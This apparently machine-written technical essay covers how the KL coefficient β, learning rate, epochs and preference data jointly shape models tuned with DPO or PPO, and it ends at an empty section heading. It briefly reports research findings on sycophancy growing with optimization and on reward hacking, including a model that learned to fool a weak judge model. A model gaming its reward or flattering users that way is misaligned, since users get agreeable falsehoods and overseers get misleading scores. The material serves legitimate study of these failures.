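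Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, instead of training at several values of β. A larger N has a similar effect to a smaller β. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. The same SFT model also became more sycophantic after PPO tuning. These results support the claim about direction, but they don't test the division by β.

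*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on that point. In the exact solution, changing β multiplies all the differences between responses in $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ by the same factor. The reference model and one tuned model are therefore enough to calculate the tuned model for any other β. Liu and colleagues trained a summarization model at β = 0.1 and used a token-by-token approximation of this calculation to imitate models trained at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. They then trained models at those values for comparison. On 1,000 test prompts, the imitations and the retrained models generally had similar win rates according to a judge model. However, win rates are a coarse measure, and the agreement might be worse for a particular behavior.

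### Larger rewards or a smaller β?

Two further results follow from the formula. Both are derivations, not experimental findings.

Rewards and β enter the solution of the KL-penalized objective only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ gives exactly the same model as dividing β by $c$. If new data only increase all the reward gaps by the same factor, no test of the tuned model can distinguish their effect from that of a lower β.

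A team could easily change its data in a way that acts like a change in β without meaning to. Suppose it hires more careful labelers, who agree with one another more often. Pairs that used to split 60–40 now split 69–31, which doubles their log-odds. If the log-odds of all the other pairs double too, the new data has the same effect as halving β, even though the team changed no hyperparameters.

The equivalence also means that a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used KL coefficients of up to 500 because its reward was a squared error of large magnitude. With coefficients that high, training would barely change an ordinary chatbot.

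Some training methods break the equivalence by rescaling β or the rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL distance near a target. If all the rewards were doubled, this adjustment would double β too, and the final model would stay the same. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of responses to each prompt, divides the rewards by their spread within the group, which also cancels $c$.

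### A test over many behaviors

The second derivation uses several behaviors at once. With a constant extra reward for each behavior, and behaviors that occur independently under the reference model, every log-odds shift is that behavior's own gap divided by the same β. Changing β multiplies all the shifts by one factor, while most changes to the data alter their ratios. An invented example:

| Behavior | Shift, old data, β = 0.1 | Shift, old data, β = 0.05 | Shift, new data, β = 0.1 |
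|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Refusal of harmless prompts | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Long answers | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

If only β changes, plotting the new model's shifts against the old model's puts all the points on a straight line through the origin. Points off the line suggest that something else changed, but a straight line doesn't prove that β was responsible, since increasing all the rewards by the same factor would also produce one.

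If both the data and β changed, the shifts would be 6.0, −1.0 and 4.4. The team can separate the causes only if it knows that the new data left at least one gap unchanged. If that gap is the one for refusal, the team can infer from the doubled refusal shift that β was halved, and attribute the remaining threefold increase in agreement to the data. Without that knowledge, the data alone could explain all the changes.

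The shifts also have to share a reference model, and calculating them prompt by prompt is safer because rates averaged over prompts with different base rates don't follow the formula exactly. A stricter version of the test compares two responses to the same prompt. The difference in their $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals their difference in reward divided by β, with no assumption about constant extra rewards or independence.

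### Rare rewards can reverse the direction

Without a constant extra reward, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example, but the numbers below are not from their paper. Every agreeing response earns a reward of 1. Of the correcting responses, 99% earn 0 and 1% earn 5, so agreeing responses earn 0.95 more on average.

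From a base rate of 20%, agreement rises to 27.0% at β = 2 and to 21.5% at β = 1, but falls to 0.8% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, a reward of 5 has a weight of about 22,000 and a reward of 1 a weight of 7.4, so the few excellent corrections dominate. Someone comparing datasets at β = 2 would conclude that these data increase agreement, but at β = 0.5 would conclude that they nearly eliminate it. Because the effect changes direction, no change of scale can remove this interaction.

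The reversal can also go the other way, with a few very highly rewarded sycophantic responses coming to dominate as β falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a related danger, which is that the KL penalty doesn't protect against the reward model's errors if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare errors are enormous.

### Real training stops short of the solution

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways tuning can fail. The target $\pi^*$ may be wrong because the reward is wrong, or training may not reach the target. The formulas above describe the target. A real run has a limited number of updates and preference pairs, and its network can't represent every distribution. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO, restricted to a subset of models, lowers the probability of preferred responses because it wrongly extrapolates to responses outside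 the dataset.

Two runs with the same target can also produce different models. In theory, training to the optimum $k$ times, each time making the latest model the new reference, is equivalent to training once with β divided by $k$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the two procedures gave equivalent results on the learned reward, but that repeatedly resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward, which the learned reward only approximates.

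The length of training also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges that followed different grading rubrics. They selected 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness. For each, one rubric emphasized the value and another suppressed it. The emphasizing rubrics raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, relative to the suppressing ones, by an average of 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000, whereas 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The rubrics stayed the same throughout, so the measured effect of the reward depended on when training stopped.

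## Are KL strength, learning rate and number of epochs separate causes?

A lower β, a higher learning rate and extra epochs all tend to move a model further from its reference model. If a behavior depends only on how far the model has moved, these settings are interchangeable, and it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible. If they also affect the direction of the move, they are separate causes and a study has to vary each one. Experiments suggest that the settings are interchangeable for some outcomes, but not in general.

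The effects of these settings are easy to confuse. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) used DPO to train a retrieval system for health insurance approvals. Accuracy rose from 79.5% at β = 0.5 to 85.5% at β = 1 and 92.0% at β = 3, and the paper attributes the gain to the stronger KL constraint. But the number of epochs also rose, from 500 to 1,000 and then 2,000, so longer training could explain the gain equally well. A larger β keeps a model closer to the reference, while more epochs let it move further away, so these results don't show whether the best model was the closest to the reference or the furthest from it.

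### The KL penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how response quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then tuned a language model against a proxy with PPO and used the gold model to check whether the responses were actually improving.

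The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. A formula with two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, described the gold reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient while keeping the language model and the proxy the same. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance as runs without one but settled at an earlier point, so the penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early.

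This suggests that the preference data and the hyperparameters have separate effects. The data help determine the shape of the curve, because $a$ and $b$ vary with the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The KL coefficient and the length of training determine how far the model moves along the curve.

At the same KL distance, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one but no higher gold reward, so the proxy overstated their quality more. PPO also limits how much the model changes at each step, which slows its drift from the starting point. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues didn't know why. They warned that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to other hyperparameters.

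One of their side experiments separates epochs from data, though only for reward model training. Training for four epochs instead of one left the gold reward unchanged, while training for one epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. Both changes quadruple the number of updates, so the improvement must have come from the additional pairs.

### Later tests

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with other functions. They trained models of three sizes for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries, at seven values of β, and saved four checkpoints during each run. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

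The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL distance grew, and the formula from Gao and colleagues fitted it well. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL distance, though a quadratic in the square root of the distance fitted about as well as the formula. Models with a loose KL constraint often performed best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the distance kept growing. Stopping those models early would have helped in much the same way as raising β.

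However, every run used the same learning rate, so the study can't show whether the learning rate also acts through distance alone. A good overall fit could also hide small differences between values of β. β isn't a substitute for measuring the distance either, because the same β produced much larger distances in the smallest model than in the others, and smaller distances with IPO than with DPO.

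The study also suggests that KL distance affects what a model learns as well as how much. Response length explained more of the variation in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ when the KL distance was small, so models may learn simple features such as length first and subtler ones later. If so, a lower β wouldn't increase all behaviors in proportion, and a change in β alone could fail the straight-line test from the previous section.

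How much a KL penalty matters depends on the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve school math problems. When a rule checked the answers, accuracy was 72.4% with a KL penalty and 72.9% without one. When a weak judge model supplied the reward, accuracy was 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it, because the model learned to fool the judge. These are single runs, but the second difference is large, at 53.6 percentage points.

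Some recent large projects have dropped the KL penalty, especially when the reward comes from a rule. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't fix the reward. Without the penalty, how far the model moves depends more on the learning rate and the number of updates.

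### What β does to a DPO update

The gradient of the DPO loss shows when β and the learning rate are interchangeable. Let Δ be the margin of a pair, meaning the difference between the two logarithms in the loss, $h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)$. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its derivative is:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

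The derivative is negative, so an update that lowers the loss tends to widen the margin. The derivative's size is β times the probability that the model assigns to the label being wrong. Before training, Δ is zero and this probability is 50%, so the size is β/2. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, confirmed on a 4-billion-parameter model that the initial gradient was proportional to β, to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

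In plain gradient descent, the size of a step is proportional to the gradient, so lowering β also shrinks the steps, much as lowering the learning rate does. A lower β can therefore leave the model closer to the reference, the opposite of what most people expect. In Kruzhilov's runs, the final KL distance per token rose from 0.54 at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at much smaller values of β the model barely moved.

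Most teams use Adam or a variant such as AdamW. These optimizers divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Multiplying every gradient by 10 also multiplies the estimate by 10, so the step stays the same. This largely cancels the factor of β at the front of the derivative, so the learning rate determines how fast the model changes early in training. The cancellation isn't perfect, and Kruzhilov found that very small values of β still suppressed training under AdamW.

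After that, β matters mainly through the second factor, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which changes little until βΔ approaches 1. The margin at which this happens is 10 for β = 0.1 and 100 for β = 0.01. The table shows the size of the derivative as a percentage of its starting value:

| Margin Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 54% | 95% |
| 30 | 9% | 85% |
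| 100 | 0.01% | 54% |

A run that ends while most margins are well below 10 will therefore look much the same at both values of β. A team that compared the two values only in such runs might conclude that β has no effect, and miss the difference that appears with longer training or a higher learning rate.

The table also shows that β differs from the learning rate because it changes the relative weights of the pairs. Adam can compensate, after a delay, for a decline in weight that affects every pair equally, but it can't restore the relative weights. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 30 has less than a tenth of the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. At β = 0.01, it has 85%. The higher β therefore concentrates training on pairs the model hasn't learned yet, including mislabeled ones, while the lower β keeps widening margins that are already large. This could lead to different behavior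 even at the same KL distance.

The training loss is a poor measure of distance from the reference model because it depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A margin of 10 at β = 0.1 and a margin of 100 at β = 0.01 both give a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL distances from the reference differed several-fold.

### When the labels never disagree

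In the exact solution from the previous section, β determines how far the model finally moves, provided the rewards are finite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that this condition fails when one response wins every comparison. The Bradley–Terry model can then match the labels only with an infinite difference in reward, which remains infinite when divided by β. The best solution under DPO therefore gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever β is.

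This situation is common because many datasets contain only one label per pair. Even if 20% of labelers would have chosen the other response, the dataset records a unanimous preference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran DPO in a toy setting with three possible responses, one of which beat both of the others. At every KL coefficient they tried, DPO ended up always giving the winning response.

IPO, an alternative to DPO, trains toward a fixed margin of 1/(2β) instead of an ever larger one. If the reference model gives each of two responses half the time, the ideal IPO model gives the winner 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. The IPO paper suggests that RLHF with a separate reward model may also avoid an ever larger margin in practice, because reward models tend to underfit labels that always favor the same response, which keeps the rewards finite.

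For DPO with labels that never disagree, there is no finite margin at which training would stop, so the learning rate and the number of epochs ultimately limit the movement. But β still affects the pace. With plain gradient descent on a single pair, the margin eventually grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, divided by β. Doubling the length of training then adds about 0.69/β to the margin, which is about 7 at β = 0.1 and 69 at β = 0.01. This is consistent with the strong effect of β on distance that Rafailov and colleagues observed after one epoch. It also means that the effect of β on the margin depends on the number of epochs, and vice versa.

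Real datasets are usually less extreme than the toy examples. They often contain similar pairs with conflicting labels, and a model that treats those pairs alike can't widen all their margins at once. Data labeled by a rule may have no such conflicts. In the part of the OLMo 3 data where the larger model's response always wins, no additional pair would favor the smaller model's style. Whether β can stop the model from moving therefore depends partly on how the team labeled its data.

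Even controlling the margin doesn't control the whole model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes both DPO and IPO because their losses constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the data compares the first two twice and each wins once. The DPO loss is the same whether the model splits its probability evenly between those two or gives nearly all of it to the third, which never appeared in the data.

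### Comparing runs at the same KL distance

Since neither β nor the loss reveals the distance, a team has to measure it. To test whether several configurations act only through distance, it can:

1. train on the same data with each configuration and save checkpoints throughout every run;
2. sample responses from each checkpoint to a fixed set of prompts, and average $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over them to estimate the KL distance;
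3. measure the behavior at the same checkpoints;
4. plot the behavior against the distance, with a separate curve for each configuration.

If the curves coincide, the settings affected the behavior only by changing how far the model moved, at least over the range tested. If a run with a higher learning rate is more sycophantic than the others at every distance, the learning rate has some additional effect.

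*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used a simpler version of this plot to compare PPO with a new algorithm. It varied the KL coefficient for each algorithm and plotted final reward against final KL distance, for both summarization and dialogue. The two curves were very similar, and the remaining differences seemed to be mostly noise. Comparing rewards at a single KL coefficient would have been less informative, because one algorithm might have moved further from the reference model.

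Two details can distort the comparison. The KL distance of a whole response tends to grow with its length, so teams need to consistently use either distance per response or distance per token. Checkpoints from the middle of a run can also differ from the final model of a shorter run, because most schedules lower the learning rate toward the end. Training some shorter runs with their own complete schedules would show whether this matters.

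### Does matching remove the effect it is meant to explain?

The main objection is the one raised earlier against forcing two runs to the same KL distance, which is that this can remove part of the effect. The invented example with four runs shows how serious this can be. If agreement with false claims is the only behavior that changes, the four models have these KL distances:

| Data and β | Agreement | KL distance |
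|---|---|---|
| Old data, β = 0.1 | 40.5% | 0.11 |
| Old data, β = 0.05 | 64.9% | 0.47 |
| New data, β = 0.1 | 83.4% | 0.93 |
| New data, β = 0.05 | 99.0% | 1.54 |

At β = 0.1, the new data raised agreement by 42.9 points by moving the model further in the same direction. All four models lie on the same curve, so the old and new data would produce the same rate of agreement at equal distances. Matching on distance therefore removes the entire effect, which could wrongly suggest that the data made no difference.

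The matched comparison tests only whether the new data did anything besides move the model further. Measuring the effect of replacing the data requires the unmatched comparison. Reporting both would show how much of the difference is associated with how far the model moved.

Matching runs by distance can also introduce bias. Suppose a higher learning rate usually moves the model further, and a researcher keeps only runs that ended at the same distance. The remaining runs with a high learning rate will have moved unusually little, and those with a low rate unusually far. Whatever made them unusual, such as the order of the data, may also have affected the behavior. Comparing full curves from every run, with several seeds for each configuration, avoids discarding runs. It doesn't completely solve the problem, because it still compares models at equal distances, and distance is itself an outcome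 of training.

### Equal distances in different directions

Two models can be the same KL distance from the reference model and still behave very differently. Gao and colleagues pointed out that some changes to a model increase the KL distance without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change could alter behavior substantially. They found that best-of-N selection needed much less KL distance than PPO to achieve a similar improvement, and advised against using KL distance to compare optimization methods.

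The same problem arises when comparing datasets. Suppose a third dataset raises agreement from 20% to 40.5%, like the old data at β = 0.1, but also raises the share of long answers from 50% to 90%. If the two behaviors are independent, the change in length adds 0.37 to the KL distance, for a total of 0.48. The old data at β = 0.05 gave almost the same distance, but with 64.9% agreement. The third dataset would look better at preventing sycophancy only because much of its KL distance came from longer answers.

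*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a real difference of this kind. Its method discourages a model from using tokens that the reward model's training data doesn't support in that context. The gold reward kept rising at distances where runs with an ordinary KL penalty had already started to deteriorate, probably because the proxy reward model was more reliable on familiar text. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones.

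The reference resets from the previous section also change the relationship between distance and quality. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with the ordinary penalty, and no fixed β matched the result with resets. Resets didn't help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 82.0% with them and 82.5% without.

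These experiments changed the algorithm or the form of the penalty, so they don't show that β, learning rate and epochs change the model in different ways when everything else stays fixed. The closest evidence is from Gao and colleagues, who found that adding a KL penalty gave a higher proxy reward at the same KL distance. DPO also weights pairs unevenly, which is another reason to expect some difference, but its size would have to be measured.

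A team can check the direction of change by plotting several behaviors instead of one. It can also measure the KL divergence between two tuned models, using responses sampled from each on a set of prompts. If both models have a divergence of 1 from the reference but close to zero from each other, they give nearly the same distribution of responses to those prompts, and the difference in settings hardly matters there. If they are far apart, their equal distance from the reference is a coincidence, and the settings need to be treated separately.

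## Do comparisons between preference datasets survive a change of hyperparameters?

If one preference dataset gives a better model than another at a particular learning rate and β, a team that trains at other settings needs to know whether the same dataset would still give the better model. In preference tuning, there is good evidence that the best settings depend on the dataset, but much less on whether the ranking of datasets changes with the settings. The clearest example of a reversed ranking comes from pretraining.

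### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

In an early experiment on this question, *β-DPO* (Wu et al.) trained Pythia models on two versions of HH-RLHF. The "low gap" version was the original dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, where people had chosen between two fairly similar responses. The "high gap" version kept each chosen response but replaced the rejected one with the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model. Every run lasted one epoch. The outcome measure was the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

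For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from about 42% to 33% with the low-gap data but increased it with the high-gap data. Because these effects have opposite signs, no order-preserving rescaling of the win rate can remove the interaction between β and the dataset.

Wu and colleagues think that similar pairs are more informative, so the model benefits from the larger updates a low β allows, but that a low β causes overfitting on pairs that are easy to tell apart. Another possible explanation is that the labels never conflict in the high-gap version, because the SFT model's output always loses, and a larger β may have helped there by slowing the growth of the margin. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since replacing the rejected responses changed their similarity to the chosen ones, their source and the consistency of the labels at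 once.

When the two versions were mixed, the win rate with ordinary DPO was about 50% if a tenth or a fifth of the pairs were high-gap and 48% at three tenths, but it dropped to 29% at four tenths. To remedy this, Wu and colleagues raise β for batches in which the model already assigns the responses very different rewards, and lower it for the others. This improved the win rate at four tenths to 35%. It also complicates attribution, because with this method changing the data automatically changes β as well.

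### Nine configurations on two datasets

Mahadik and colleagues published a much larger test in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes separately on Dolci-Instruct-DPO (the OLMo 3 preference data) and UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT model at each size. On each dataset, they used all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04).

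They scored the results on 11 benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares responses, and seven are static benchmarks with fixed scoring rules. To combine them, they subtracted each benchmark's mean across configurations, divided by its standard deviation, and averaged the results into a single score $Z$. The regret of configuration $i$ is then:

$$\text{regret}_i = \frac{Z_{\max} - Z_i}{Z_{\max} - Z_{\min}}$$

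Regret is 0 for the best configuration in the grid and 1 for the worst. To measure how well settings transfer, they took the best configuration for one dataset and calculated its regret on the other:

| Model size | Best for Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best for UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Regret of Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
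| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine configurations for each dataset was the worst for the other. Regret is relative to the spread within the grid, so a regret of 1 could still mean a small loss of quality. But the Elo spread at 4 billion parameters was larger than the gain from DPO itself, which suggests that the loss can be large.

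These results call for caution because Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration with one seed and compared only two datasets. Every winning configuration is at an edge of the grid, with the lowest β for Dolci and the highest learning rate for UltraFeedback, so the best settings may lie outside it. The winner also depended on the choice of benchmarks. When they resampled the 11 benchmarks with replacement, the original winner stayed on top in only 48–71% of the resamples, depending on model size.

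The UltraFeedback runs also had about a quarter as many updates, because that dataset is smaller. A higher learning rate may have made up for the missing updates, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the content of the two datasets. The higher β for UltraFeedback is harder to explain this way, since a higher β limits how much the model changes. But with so few updates, the margins may have stayed too small for β to matter much, and the best value of β could be due to chance. Training on a random 60,000 pairs from Dolci would help settle whether dataset size explains these differences.

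### Best by which measure?

Chat and static benchmarks conflicted even more at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion. With the Dolci data, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat. The chat benchmarks tended to agree with one another, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size. For the static benchmarks, the averages were between −0.10 and 0.27, so settings that are good for one skill may be poor for another.

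Choosing settings by validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out pairs, would take less compute, but it worked poorly. The configuration with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.53 on all benchmarks combined, and for the smallest model it scored worst of all configurations on the chat benchmarks. Across all model sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and a high overall score was only 0.14. This is partly because losses at different values of β aren't comparable, but even among runs with the same β, the correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

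### A different best configuration doesn't imply a different ranking

If the best configuration changes with the dataset, the data and the hyperparameters interact. It doesn't follow that the datasets change places. These invented scores show the difference:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset A** | 60 | 50 |
| **Dataset B** | 40 | 48 |
| **Dataset C** | 52 | 58 |

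Dataset A does best at the low learning rate, while B and C do best at the high one. Using A's best learning rate for B or C gives a regret of 1, as does using theirs for A. A still beats B at both rates, so their ranking doesn't change. But the ranking of A and C reverses, with A leading by 8 points at the low rate and trailing by 8 at the high one.

A ranking can also reverse when regret is zero. If C scored 58 at the low rate and 52 at the high one, A and C would have the same best setting and a regret of zero, but their ranking would still reverse between the two rates. So the zero regret for the smallest Qwen3 model doesn't guarantee that dataset comparisons at that size hold when the hyperparameters change.

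Regret compares configurations within a single dataset, so the figures from Mahadik and colleagues can't show which dataset produced the better model, or whether that changed across the grid. They released the benchmark scores for every run, so readers could check.

### Rankings that mostly held

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a ranking more directly in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, they sampled five responses and used a reward model to calculate the probability that each response would beat each of the others. The variance of these probabilities is high when the responses differ a lot in quality. They then trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. Each set has the same number of prompts, so the amount of training stays the same.

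The high-variance half came first or tied for first on every measure at β = 0.1, for two models and two datasets. It came first again at β = 0.01. The order of the random and low-variance halves was less stable. For Llama 3.1 trained on UltraFeedback, their length-controlled win rates were 34.9% and 34.8% respectively at β = 0.1, but 34.0% and 34.9% at β = 0.01.

These results suggest that changing β doesn't change which half wins, but they are weak evidence on the size of the interaction, meaning how much the lead depends on β. In the Llama runs on UltraFeedback, the high-variance half's lead over the low-variance half on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, grew from 1.5 points to 4.7 when β fell. In the runs on Chatbot Arena data, its lead in length-controlled win rate shrank from 3.3 points to 1.1. Each score has a standard error of 1–2 points. An interaction combines four scores, so if the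 errors are independent, its standard error is twice as large, at 2–4 points. The two changes, 3.2 and 2.2 points, are within that range. Guo and colleagues also used a single learning rate, so they didn't test whether the comparison depends on it.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared five public preference datasets on eight models. TuluDPO gave the highest average score, but the lower rankings changed between models. The ORPO dataset, which shares its name with the training method, scored higher than UltraFeedback on Llama 3.1 (52.1 to 51.4) but slightly lower on Apertus (46.5 to 46.7).

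The eight models didn't all use the same settings, so TuluDPO's lead held under some variation in hyperparameters. But the settings changed only when the model changed, and they didn't vary widely. Learning rates ranged from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2.5\times10^{-6}$, and seven of the eight models used a β of 5 with a length-normalized loss. A clear lead may well hold over such a range, but datasets within a point of each other can easily change order.

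### A reversal in pretraining

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a clearer example of a reversal, in pretraining, in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. The original DCLM gave a lower validation loss and higher accuracy on downstream tests at one learning rate, but the version with less repetition was better on both at a slightly higher one. Both learning rates were typical choices, and each result is an average over three seeds. Changing other settings, such as batch size and weight decay, affected the rankings less.

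To explain this, Wang and colleagues consider a single step of gradient descent with learning rate η. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss on a dataset, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, which describes its curvature. The change in validation loss is approximately:

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{val}}\cdot g \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\; g^{\top} H g$$

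The first term is the benefit of the step, which is large when the training data push the model in the direction that lowers the validation loss. The second usually raises the loss, because the step overshoots along directions where the loss curves sharply. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term but quadruples the second. A dataset that pushes the model more directly toward lower validation loss can therefore outperform another at a low learning rate but do worse than it at a higher one.

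In this invented example, alignment is $g_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ and curvature is $g^{\top}Hg$. The last three columns give the change in validation loss, so a more negative number is better:

| | Alignment | Curvature | η = 0.01 | η = 0.06 | Best η for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dataset A** | 1.0 | 20 | −0.0090 | −0.024 | −0.025 (η = 0.05) |
| **Dataset B** | 0.8 | 10 | −0.0075 | −0.030 | −0.032 (η = 0.08) |

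The ranking changes at η = 0.04, where the two datasets give the same result.

### Would tiny learning rates help?

Wang and colleagues address this by comparing datasets using small models and a learning rate one or two orders of magnitude below the usual one, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 pretraining datasets, with a larger GPT-2 model as the target. To find the true ranking, they tuned the larger model's hyperparameters separately for each dataset. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, their rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with the true one. With learning rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three model families they tried.

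The one-step expansion explains why the ranking of two datasets can reverse better than it justifies comparing them at a tiny learning rate. In the example above, dataset A is ahead at a tiny learning rate, but B is better when each has its own best rate. The maximum benefit of a step is the alignment squared divided by twice the curvature, so curvature still matters at the best rates. The case for tiny learning rates rests on the experiments and on a theorem about simple networks whose first layer is random and fixed. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, the ranking of two datasets will very probably match their ranking in an infinitely wide network. The theorem assumes noise-free labels, which preference data rarely have.

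There appears to be no published test of this remedy in preference tuning, and there are reasons to doubt it would work as well there. Wang and colleagues judged datasets mainly by validation loss, which Mahadik and colleagues found to be a poor guide to the quality of DPO models. A run with a tiny learning rate also mostly shows the direction in which the data first moves the model. In the earlier example where a few very highly rewarded corrections reversed the effect of the data, such a run would probably show only the initial rise in agreement.

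In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs an influence score, which is the alignment term from the expansion applied to a single pair. They then split the pairs into thirds by score and continued DPO training on each third. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the loss on held-out pairs, while training on the top third lowered it and then raised it again, and training on the bottom third raised it. If alignment were a reliable guide, the top third should have done best. The experiment used subsets of one dataset at ordinary learning rates, so it doesn't test the remedy itself, but it suggests that the first-order term is less informative about preference data than about pretraining data.

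### The case for one shared configuration

A study that compares datasets must either train on all of them with the same settings or tune the settings for each one. Djuhera and colleagues used the same settings across datasets for each model, to make the comparison fair. If two runs differ only in their data, any difference in outcome must come from the data or from chance. Sharing settings also takes less compute than tuning them for each dataset, and it prevents researchers from tuning more carefully for a dataset they favor.

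However, a shared configuration usually favors some datasets over others. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, Djuhera and colleagues took their settings from the published recipe for Tülu 3, an open model whose preference dataset, TuluDPO, ranked first in their comparison. TuluDPO may be the best dataset, since it also led on models with other recipes, but some of its advantage could come from settings chosen to suit it.

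In the worst case, the shared setting breaks the model. *Less is More* (2025) describes DPO runs on 6,000 selected UltraFeedback pairs, with β = 0.01 and two epochs. The models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens. In one run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses fell from −600 to −4,600. Lowering the learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$ prevented the problem, as did stopping after one epoch. Someone who had tried only the original configuration might have blamed the data.

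### The case for tuning each dataset separately

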